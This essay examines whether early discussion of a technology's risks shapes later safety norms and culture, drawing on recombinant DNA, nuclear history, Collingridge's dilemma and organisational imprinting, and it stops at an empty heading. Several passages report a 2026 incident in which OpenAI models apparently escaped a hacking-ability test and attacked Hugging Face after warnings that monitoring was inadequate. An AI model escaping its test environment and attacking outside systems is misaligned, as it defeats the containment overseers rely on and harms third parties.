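# How Early Public Discussion of Technology Risk Shapes Later Safety Norms and Organisational Culture

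## What the question asks and how an answer could be checked

Early discussion of a technology's risks takes place before people use the technology widely and before its first serious accident. Physicists held such discussions about nuclear weapons, biologists about genetic engineering, and computer scientists about networked software and artificial intelligence. Some stayed inside laboratories and ministries, and some reached the newspapers. Whether they did any good is a question for historians, psychologists and people who study organisations. If an early warning makes people work more carefully ten or twenty years later, anyone who sees a hazard coming should speak up soon and choose their words with care. If it makes no difference, it would be better to prepare for the accident instead.

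### Three answers

One answer is that early discussion builds habits while a field is still small. When a few laboratories do all the work, the people who need to agree on a precaution can meet in one room. They then train the students who will run the next laboratories. Newcomers copy what they see their seniors do, and after some years the precaution is routine, even for people who never heard the original argument.

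The opposing answer is that safety culture comes only after an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, an article about a resignation at the AI company OpenAI in October 2026, gives the common version, that nuclear engineering and aviation learned safety through disasters and their lessons were "written in blood". Supporters can point to the founding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) says American nuclear operators set up as their own safety body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They can also point to the phrase "safety culture", which came into use through an international review of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. An accident may be necessary for safety culture, but it is not enough to produce it. Kiyoshi Kurokawa,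 who chaired a Japanese inquiry into the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, concluded that Japan's nuclear industry had contrived to learn little from either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

A third possibility is that early warnings do harm. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was one of a few scientists who learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and he voiced concern about the safety of his own work. According to the magazine Distillations, the things that went wrong afterwards were a pause in research, threats of regulation, public outcry and political grandstanding. If the hazard was small, all this disruption brought little protection. A warning could also do damage by making developers associate safety with a technology's opponents, so that they defend themselves when they might otherwise have listened.

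These answers could be combined. Early discussion might produce rules that nobody enforces until an accident gives them a reason to, or it might supply the people and ideas that speed up the response to an accident.

### The terms

A warning about a technology picks out one hazard among several, and it usually implies who is responsible and what they should do. That choice is the *risk framing*. The idea comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent so as to promote "a particular problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation" (quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Recombinant DNA was framed in two very different ways. After a scientific meeting in 1973, two of its co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the heads of the American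 scientific and medical academies that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" (quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*). Many at the meeting wanted a committee to study the matter and recommend guidelines. *Gene Envy*, a 1977 book review in The Harvard Crimson, saw a more basic problem, which was that the researchers themselves had decided how and whether the work should continue. The letter's framing implies a need for a panel of experts, while the review's implies that outsiders should have a say in the decision.

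An answer has to define when discussion stops being early, which can be hard to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the breach was serious, that its immediate consequences were limited, and that many people called it a "warning shot". Someone who counts this as AI's first serious accident will treat any later safety reform as support for the view that accidents shape safety norms, while someone who does not will see the breach as one more episode of early discussion.

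A *safety norm* is a shared expectation among developers about what they must or must not do for safety, whether or not any law requires it. *Safety culture* is the set of attitudes and habits in an organisation that decide how much attention safety gets when it competes with other aims. The standard definition comes from *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group defines safety culture as the traits and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants take precedence over other concerns and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". It wanted attention in proportion to the hazard, which is harder to achieve than equal attention to everything. It added that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically. The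 US nuclear regulator made the competition between aims more explicit in its 2011 definition, which includes a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

A laboratory can have a safety norm without a safety culture. Suppose its handbook says researchers must handle modified bacteria only inside a sealed cabinet, and everyone who works there agrees that they should. If they thought the rule was silly, the laboratory would have a rule but no norm. Then a rival group comes close to publishing, people start working at the open bench because it is faster, and the head of the laboratory says nothing. The researchers still share the expectation, but they put speed ahead of safety when the two conflict. Something close to this happened in 1977. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), scientists at the University of California admitted breaking new federal rules on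 recombinant DNA during a well-publicised experiment with a rat insulin gene. Others in the field were already asking how the group had finished so quickly under the rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Those questions suggest that people in the profession still held the norm even though one group had broken the rule.

Researchers rarely have time to observe from the inside how an organisation behaves under pressure, so they often measure something simpler, *safety climate*, which is what staff say in surveys about the priority of safety at their workplace. Griffin and Curcuruto give the widely used definition, "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) distinguish culture from climate by method, with culture studied through observation and interviews and climate through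 a questionnaire. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that, because safety competes with productivity, the informative perceptions concern the policies that managers carry out and the behaviour that they reward. A good questionnaire asks about these rather than whether the company has a safety policy.

### Who hears a warning

Warnings go to four kinds of audience, and each can do different things with them.

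Colleagues who are warned in private can change a procedure the next morning, but they can also ignore the warning without consequence, since nobody outside knows of it. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, whose account is relayed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and added no security measures. The newspaper had seen messages, but the account comes largely from the employees, who spoke without authorisation.

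Some warnings go to government in secret, as when physicists warned Washington in 1945 about an atomic arms race, before the public knew that the bomb existed. A state can fund, forbid or reorganise on a scale that no laboratory can. But a secret warning reaches only the people officials choose to tell. The National Research Council found that, before the Fukushima accident, Japanese regulators did not tell the country's utilities about American requirements for handling events worse than a plant's design allowed for, even after the Americans had made those requirements public.

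When a profession hears a warning publicly, as it did through the Singer and Söll letter, its members can hold one another to account, which gives a norm its force. The general public can press politicians, refuse products and demand a voice, but hearing a warning does not give it a part in the decision. Recombinant DNA researchers first called public attention to the possible hazards in July 1974. Three years later, a Harvard Crimson reviewer complained that they had kept non-scientists almost entirely out of the regulatory process. The government's advisory committee on recombinant DNA had one non-scientist among its 16 members.

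The audience also determines what later scholars can find. Private emails surface when reporters look for them after an accident, secret memoranda surface when archives open, and open letters are public from the start. Any collection of early discussions will therefore overrepresent public ones.

### What might change afterwards

Five outcomes could follow from a warning, each further removed from the public discussion than the last. The more distant outcomes matter more but are harder to trace back to the warning.

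The first effect to look for is attention, such as articles, meetings and board agenda items. Attention is easy to count, but it proves little about whether early discussion shaped later norms or culture, because more talk about a risk is nearly the same thing as the discussion whose effects are in doubt.

The next kind of evidence is written rules, such as guidelines, company policies or laws. They are better evidence because somebody had to agree to them, but conduct can fall far short of them. Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that commits its members to give safety due priority, and its government reported on how it was carrying out the treaty in 2004, 2007 and 2010. TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, was also committed to safety culture on paper. The National Research Council nonetheless found strong evidence of a deficient safety culture at both the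 company and its regulator. TEPCO had admitted, for instance, to falsifying reports to the regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. A current dispute at OpenAI also concerns the difference between written policy and conduct. David Robinson helped to draft the company's written safety policy, the preparedness framework, then resigned in 2026, saying that the company's culture was broken. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. People inside such a company and critics outside it can quote the same document to support opposite conclusions about its conduct.

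Spending on safety is harder to fake than attitudes. The IAEA group wanted nuclear operators to employ enough experienced staff to carry out safety duties "without undue haste or pressure", and outsiders can check staffing levels directly. Budgets can still mislead if managers relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

Culture refers to daily practice, and an organisation's own description of its practice is almost worthless as evidence. The group predicted that everyone in the nuclear business would read its account of good safety culture and say, "But this is what we do already". It therefore attached a long list of specific questions for organisations to ask themselves, and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist. Surveys of safety climate are the usual substitute for direct observation, and they range from questionnaires that measure a single factor to ones that measure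 twelve.

People ultimately care about accidents, but accident records are a poor measure of safety. Serious accidents are rare, so a clean record may mean that a workplace is safe or only that too little time has passed for one to happen. Minor accidents are more common, but many go unrecorded. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites an audit suggesting that employees leave up to two thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, some because they fear discipline and others because they would lose a bonus.

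The direction of cause is uncertain as well. Payne et al. (2010) explain in *Leading and lagging* that a survey can serve as a leading indicator if it precedes the accidents it is compared with. Many studies instead compared a survey with injuries that had already happened. Beus and colleagues pooled the two designs separately and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found that climate correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but it mixed the perceptions of individuals with those of whole groups. The newer result gives some support to the accident answer, but it concerns ordinary workplace injuries and is not direct evidence about disasters or new technologies.

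### Why proof is difficult

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the early discussion (the *counterfactual*). According to Distillations, when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg in a 1977 television interview whether he regretted having spoken out, Berg tried to avoid the question. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", he said, and he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. His reluctance was reasonable. A successful warning is also hard to tell from a false alarm, because no disaster follows either one.

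Only a handful of technologies have had a documented debate about their dangers before wide use, and they differ in cost, secrecy, commercial pressure and the kind of harm they threaten. They are also not independent of one another. Robinson, for example, wants AI companies to borrow the safeguards of nuclear power and aviation. When a newer industry copies an older one, its good practice may owe more to the older industry's accidents than to early discussion of its own dangers.

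Scholars mostly study famous cases. Recombinant DNA is prominent in the literature largely because of the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. A warning that quietly led to precautions, without a conference or a dispute, leaves historians little to write about. Accidents also distort the sample, because investigators work backwards from the event and generally find that someone had foreseen it. The emails at OpenAI, for example, came to light after the attack on Hugging Face. To judge how well such emails predict problems, we would need to know how many similar ones preceded launches at which nothing went wrong, and newspapers have little reason to look for those.

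Finally, warnings tend to come from people already inclined to caution. Berg, for example, raised doubts about his own experiments. If careful scientists both speak up early and run careful laboratories, early discussion and good practice will go together even if the discussion has no effect. Similarly, a company whose founders worry about a hazard will discuss it in public and spend money on it, but the worry, rather than the discussion, may be the reason for the spending. A convincing study would have to test whether the discussion changed the behaviour of people who were not worried at the beginning.

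### What finding would favour each answer

| Answer | A finding in its favour | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early discussion builds habits | Before any accident, laboratories or firms that took part in early discussion work more carefully than similar ones that did not, and their initial sceptics do so too | Daily practice is the same in both groups, or the difference exists only on paper |
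| Safety culture comes only after an accident | Spending and daily practice stay flat through years of warnings, then rise soon after an accident, by as much in fields without early discussion as in fields with it | A field reaches careful daily practice with no serious accident behind it |
| Early warnings do harm | Fields with loud early warnings lose useful research, or their developers grow more secretive, with no gain in safety | The costs fade within a few years and the precautions stay |

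Much of the evidence people cite in this debate fits every row. When a warning is followed by a guideline and then by years without a disaster, the warning may have built good habits, the hazard may have been small all along and the guideline a waste of money, or the accident that will change behaviour may not have happened yet. Dates help to separate these possibilities if someone recorded spending or practice both before and after the accident. Testing the mixed answer, in which early discussion prepares a field to learn from its first accident, requires comparing how quickly two fields changed after an accident when only one had discussed the danger beforehand.

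## Theories of why the timing of risk discussion might matter

David Collingridge made the best-known argument about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about or foresee them and are able to change the technology. Early in a technology's life, they could change it easily but do not know what to change. By the time they know, change "has become costly and slow". Collingridge called this the *dilemma of control*.

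### The dilemma step by step

Collingridge never stated his dilemma as a formal argument, but Croy (1996) does so in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they appear. Prediction fails because nobody can forecast reliably what a new technology will do, and reacting fails because the technology has grown rigid by then. Croy's conclusion that both approaches fail is stricter than Collingridge's own wording, in which control is difficult and "not rarely impossible".

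David Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but they had no way to foresee air pollution, lead in petrol or reliance on a fuel that would run out. Decades later these problems were obvious but very hard to fix.

Collingridge called this rigidity entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the established one, so changing it means changing them too. Companies, workers and customers also acquire an interest in keeping it. He described a further trap in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners assume high growth in demand, to be safe, and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, which makes the forecast appear correct.

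The economist W. Brian Arthur described a related process, *lock-in*, in 1989. Suppose two designs compete, buyers differ in which they prefer, and each design becomes more useful to everybody as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose the design they prefer. If one design happens to get far enough ahead, even people who would have liked the other choose it, and everybody buys it from then on. The winner may not be the safer design. A small push at the start could have changed the result, but later even a much larger push would fail. In Arthur's model, nobody can tell at the start which design will win, so anyone who pushes early has to do so without knowing much.

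### Collingridge's remedy and its critics

Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma aimed at better prediction and were bound to fail. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he took error to be unavoidable and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or *corrigible*. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and inexpensively, and if the damage it does is small and inexpensive to repair. When people cannot estimate the cost of a remedy in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because they lose less money if they have to abandon them.

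People can discuss a technology's risks early without a forecast, by asking how they would notice a mistake and how hard it would be to reverse. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of Collingridge's work, lists the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A developer can check for all four before anyone has been hurt.

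Croy objected that corrigibility costs money and Collingridge gave no way to decide how much of it to pay for. The price depends on the cost of monitoring, the damage that errors do and the time needed to correct them. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution. Flexible approaches can also take longer, which matters to people looking for a cure for AIDS, for example. Croy added that wholly ignorant developers would have no reason to prefer the flexible path and might as well choose at random. He concluded that developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue, and that their knowledge of most technologies lies somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. The electric car of 1990, for instance, was far easier to forecast than the petrol car of 1908.

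Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This is enough to choose between two designs that cost the same and do the same job, because the one that is easier to undo is the better choice. But Croy is right that deciding how much performance or speed to give up for flexibility requires some prediction.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions that a technology has an early and a late stage, that knowledge means knowledge of consequences, and that control comes from politicians acting on an industry from outside. They argue that much modern research has practical purposes from the outset, so people can debate those purposes early even if they cannot predict the results. They also worry that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly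 might develop no new technology.

The environmental lawyer Edward Parson offers a more historical criticism in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. He accepts that technologies tend to become harder to control as their risks become better known, but points out that industrial democracies have brought many environmental and safety risks under control since the 1970s. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Chemists can work out what a new engine's exhaust will do because, as Parson puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators still tend to act late, as when governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before requiring cleaner ones. Such delayed control counts as success only where the damage is reversible.

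Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to explain with Collingridge's theory. Severe failures in these industries are rare and have complicated causes, so they are poorly understood. Parson argues that control has nevertheless been strong because a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and almost everyone agrees that the worst outcomes must not happen. Operators built precautions into equipment and routines without knowing exactly which failure they were guarding against, and some of those precautions were probably excessive.

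Parson's third group of successes involves research that might itself cause a catastrophe, such as the first recombinant DNA experiments. Even less was known in these cases, but public funders could attach conditions to grants or impose a *moratorium* (an agreed, temporary stop), and the few researchers involved knew one another. Parson admits that this record is open to dispute, because if the risk was truly unknowable, the assessments may have been a ritual and the good outcome luck.

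Early discussion of risk helps much less when nobody yet knows how the harm occurs. Chlorofluorocarbons were already widely used in refrigerators and spray cans when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A debate about this danger in the 1930s would have needed chemistry that did not yet exist. Parson finds that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century arose from similarly late discoveries.

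Genus and Stirling defend Collingridge on other grounds. They say that many scholars cite his dilemma but ignore his remedies, which include making experts less dogmatic and monitoring technologies long after they come into use. On their reading, he wanted to judge innovation by qualities that people can see now, such as openness and reversibility, so he did not need to foresee outcomes. They concede that he never said who counts as affected by a technology or how those people could prevail over powerful interests, and that his approach of taking small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which call for fast and large transformations.

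The two arguments for early action lead to different institutions. Parson wants governments to intervene sooner and more heavily than the evidence strictly justifies, provided they can revise the rules. He would give expert bodies more authority to do so, which he acknowledges takes some power away from elected bodies. Genus and Stirling trust experts less, citing Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. If one expert dominates an early discussion, others may adopt that expert's mistakes.

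### An invented example

Simple arithmetic shows how the two halves of the dilemma interact. Let *c* be the cost of early safety work, and *L* the later loss if nobody does it, including the cost of *retrofitting* (adding safety to a technology already in use). Let *p* be the chance that the risk is real, and *q* the chance that the early measure fits the hazard that appears.

Without early work, society can expect to lose *pL*. With it, society pays *c* for certain and still suffers *L* if the risk is real and the measure misses, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Early work is the cheaper choice when

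*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *c* < *pqL*.

If *c* = 1, *L* = 50 and *p* = 0.1, then *pL* is 5, and early work is worthwhile when 5*q* is greater than 1, which means *q* must be greater than 0.2. A measure with a 25% chance of fitting would be worth the money, even though there is a 90% chance that the risk is not real.

This also gives a way to value discussion. If the first precaution anyone thinks of has a *q* of 0.1, society would do better to wait. If a year of discussion among engineers then produces a precaution with a *q* of 0.5, early work brings an expected gain of 1.5, and society should have been willing to spend up to that much on the discussion.

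Now suppose the developer pays the whole cost of the safety work but bears only a fifth of *L*, so its own loss is 10 and the rest falls on other people.

| Chance that the measure fits (*q*) | Society's net gain (5*q* − 1) | Developer's net gain (*q* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 |

At *q* = 0.5, society gains 1.5 and the developer loses 0.5. Even if the measure were certain to fit, the developer would only break even. The developer may fully understand the risk and agree with the warning, but still have no financial reason to act. At *q* = 0.5, it would need to bear more than 40% of the loss to profit from the work.

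The one-fifth share is arbitrary, but Parson gives a reason to expect something like it. The benefits of innovation, he writes, tend to be "anticipated, concrete, immediate, and privately allocable", while the harms are unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. He also cites the ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, who argued in 1993 that people overfish because political pressure settles every uncertainty about the fish stock in favour of a bigger catch. In the example, those who profit from the technology would press for a low estimate of *p*.

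Early discussion is therefore more likely to change conduct if it changes who bears the consequences of unsafe work. Presenting a risk as the developer's responsibility could do this by leading to liability laws or making customers wary. A safety norm could do it less visibly, if scientists who neglect safety lose their colleagues' respect.

Collingridge would have rejected this calculation. He held that people deciding about a new technology act in ignorance, so they have no probabilities to multiply. The example partly supports him. If *L* were 500, the break-even *q* would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and two honest analysts could easily differ by that much early in a technology's development. The inequality is more useful for identifying which quantities people disagree about than for reaching a decision.

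### Founding conditions

Collingridge's argument is about technologies and the industries that grow around them. Sociologists have a separate reason to think that timing matters, since organisations themselves may be easiest to shape when they are young. In 1965 Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another and keep many of that period's features long afterwards. Later writers called this *organisational imprinting*, after the way a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees.

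Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more exactly in a 2013 review. As Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) report the definition in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*, an organisation goes through a brief transition when it is unusually open to its surroundings, takes up prominent features of them, and keeps those features even when the surroundings change a good deal. All of these conditions have to hold, so a company that copies its neighbours every year is not imprinted, and neither is one that learned a habit at its founding and dropped it two years later.

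Studies of business strategy suggest how a company's early choices might last. Favero and colleagues describe Warren Boeker's 1989 proposal that a company's first strategy lasts longer if the department that embodies it gained influence at the start, and that the founders' share of ownership also matters. If safety works the same way, a company that gives its first safety staff real authority should be harder to divert later than one that publishes a statement of values, though Boeker did not test this inference from strategy to safety. Finding out how long a company's culture persists requires statistical study.

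If imprinting occurs, early discussion could work even without an accurate forecast. Scientists who founded a laboratory while their field was arguing about hazards might get into the habit of asking what could go wrong, and could then apply it to dangers nobody had raised at the time. In the invented example, this habit would raise *q* for every later precaution.

The theory also implies that a single debate has limited influence, because an organisation takes up the conditions present at its own founding. A debate in 1975 could shape a laboratory founded that year, but a company founded in 1995 would take up the concerns of 1995 unless teachers, journals or regulators had continued to raise the earlier ones. If many new firms enter a field twenty years after the first warning, this continued discussion may matter more than anything the pioneers did.

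Newer work treats imprints as less permanent than the gosling comparison suggests. Marquis and Tilcsik allowed for several sensitive periods in an organisation's life, since outside shocks or internal changes can make it open to new influences again. Favero and colleagues describe four possible outcomes for an original imprint. It may persist, perhaps with a new function; grow stronger; decay, for instance when managers change or results are poor; or combine with later imprints into something different. They criticise researchers for often treating organisations as passively shaped by their environment, when founders choose what to adopt and other people in the firm resist them.

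*Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) describes a social venture whose founders left soon after setting it up. Members lower down the organisation maintained the founders' values, while the new leaders reworked them and tied them to new purposes. The founders' imprint lasted, but its function and outward form changed. One venture cannot show how common this is, but the case suggests that a safety commitment could survive in a company's vocabulary while its use changed, for example from limiting what engineers may do to helping the company recruit them.

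A serious accident could well create a new sensitive period, since it disrupts both management and rules. Imprinting is therefore compatible with both the view that early discussion builds habits and the view that accidents do.

### How a warning reaches people

Most people learn about a new hazard secondhand. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues described this process as the *social amplification of risk*. They compared information about a hazard to a signal that passes through a series of stations, such as scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. People respond to the signal they receive, and their responses have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new laws and suspicion of similar technologies. These effects can spread far beyond the people the hazard itself could have harmed.

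The strength of a signal may have little to do with the number of deaths. Parson reports that the accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The accident still led American nuclear operators to set up their own safety body. He also cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and, after controls were tightened, 13,200 in 2010. Those deaths came every year and never looked like a disaster. Amplifying a signal can therefore improve safety if alarm about a small harm leads people to prevent a large one, and weakening a signal can hide a harm already under way.

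Timing may matter because hardly anyone has direct experience of a technology still in the laboratory, whereas people who drive every day have their own sense of how dangerous cars are. The public therefore has little with which to correct the first widely reported framing, so early speakers have unusual influence whether or not they are right. But the framework is harder to apply at this stage, because saying that the public has exaggerated a risk requires knowing how large the risk is.

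### How early warnings could fail or backfire

False alarms are an obvious danger. In the invented example, it made sense to act on a risk with a probability of one in ten. Ten such warnings, all of them justified, would on average include nine false alarms, and an audience that remembers those may stop listening. If the false alarms led people to halve their estimate of *p* to 0.05, the break-even *q* would double to 0.4, and they would reject precautions they ought to take. A speaker who said "one chance in ten" probably loses less credibility after a false alarm than one who predicted a catastrophe, because the outcome doesn't contradict the stated odds.

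A warning can also fail by prompting developers to write rules mainly to keep the government from writing stricter ones. *Self-governance*, in which scientists or firms set rules for themselves with little government involvement, can be sincere, and insiders often know best what would work. But developers have a strong incentive to do it insincerely. In the example, with *q* at 0.5, the developer currently does nothing and expects to lose 1. Under a law that made it bear the whole loss, it would do the safety work and expect to pay 3.5. It would therefore gain by spending anything up to 2.5 to prevent the law, which is two and a half times the cost of the safety work. A published code that satisfied legislators but left daily practice unchanged would be well worth its cost to the developer.

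Government rules can also become formalities. Parson notes that official assessments of new technologies and environmental impacts have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, although their designers hoped they would, and have often been reduced to paperwork.

Early discussion can also divide people, particularly when the technology has a vague name. Parson's examples are genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and "fracking", labels that each cover many activities with different risks. Debates about such labels tend to polarise or turn into arguments over definitions, because nobody is discussing a particular mechanism that an expert could check. Laws based on the label then restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. A warning about a specific procedure should divide people less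 than one about a whole field, although it will probably attract less attention.

Better knowledge does not necessarily end such a dispute. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and Parson says they confirmed its likely importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. He attributes most of the later public controversy over the science to material and ideological interests opposed to controls. People had the warning and much of the knowledge, but the industries concerned were already entrenched.

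Finally, a warning that a technology could be dangerous because it is so powerful can also advertise that power to rivals, investors and governments. The disparity that Parson describes makes this worse. Those who build the technology would keep most of the benefit, while everyone would share the benefit of holding back, so the warning may give each listener a stronger reason to start than to stop. Critics say that warnings about AI fed a race between companies in this way. This is plausible only if rivals learned something new from the warnings. Developers seeking money usually praise the power of their own work, often more loudly than anyone warns about it, so a historian would have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of this promotion before blaming the warnings.

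## Case history: nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear physics produced bombs, which a government may decide to use, and power reactors, which may cause an accident if a valve sticks or an operator misreads a gauge. People warned about both technologies before either had done any harm. Mostly physicists warned governments about bombs, while engineers, and later protesters, took their warnings about reactors to a regulator.

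### Szilard's patent and his campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard is the usual example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. In 1933, shortly after fleeing Germany, he began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He thought of a chain reaction, in which a particle strikes an atom and makes it emit two particles, each of which strikes another atom, so the energy released grows very quickly. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard was the only person to concentrate on the problem over the next five years.

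Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea in June 1934. According to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, he asked the patent office to keep it secret, and it was published only in 1949. Wellerstein explained in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard chose a secret patent because military and technical officials had to see secret weapons patents, and he hoped they would pay for experiments.

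They did not, with good reason. The patent relied on a reaction that nobody had observed. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium, only at the end of 1938. Szilard had expected a different kind of reaction and wanted to start his search with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". A ministry that funded every idea this speculative would have wasted most of its money.

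When news of fission arrived, Szilard was unusually well prepared to see what it might mean, and he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish on chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, who worked with him in New York, was reluctant. They had the same facts, and Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

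Another obstacle to secrecy was that physicists who withheld a discovery could lose credit for it to others who published. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on earlier attempts to govern risky inventions, describes Szilard's solution. Researchers would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish the date of each discovery, and the editors would hold back sensitive papers until it was safe to print them.

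American, British and Danish physicists agreed to keep quiet about chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In the spring of 1939 he published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average (the accepted figure is now about 2.5), and remarked that a chain reaction seemed possible. Fermi had been willing to accept a majority decision against publication, but he saw no point in silence after Joliot-Curie's group published. By the end of April the German education ministry had banned uranium exports and held a secret meeting on military uses of fission.

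Grace, who studies early attempts to avert predicted dangers, also wrote a 72-page report on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for lessons about advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His campaign against publication was more successful. It kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged other physicists to withhold theirs. The campaign largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused to take part, and Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI cautioned that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

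*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the prospect of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, so secrecy could hide measurements but not the idea. Secrecy also made American papers on fission scarce, which the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed. Issues in Science and Technology reports that they took the scarcity as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously.

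Szilard's best-known warning was the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he helped draft and Albert Einstein signed. After receiving it, Roosevelt set up a small committee to pay for feasibility experiments. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the United States got the bomb. In his account, the decisive push came from British scientists, who concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical and persuaded Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research.

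Szilard's campaign left a lasting norm of secrecy. In Grace's interview, Wellerstein traces how, between 1939 and 1943, individual self-censorship became journal review, then civilian government secrecy, and finally military secrecy. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary. Loke, in a comparison of many technologies, rates Szilard as a success, but Szilard warned colleagues and governments privately. If he succeeded, his case is evidence for private warnings rather than public discussion.

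### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, also considered whether a single explosion could set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. An experiment that started such a reaction would have killed everyone, so they relied on calculations. They found the danger small enough to go ahead with the first test in July 1945.

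Accounts differ on how small a chance the Manhattan Project's scientists saw of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance were more than about three in a million. By her account, calculation put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Compton did not dispute Buck's version before his death in 1962, but it rests on her memory of a conversation.

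The physicists raised the most extreme hazard anyone could think of, checked it before the first test and, as far as anyone can tell, got the right answer. They could do this because they understood the physics well. But the public knew nothing about the hazard until many years later, so nobody outside the project could object to Compton's limit of three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

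### The atomic scientists' movement

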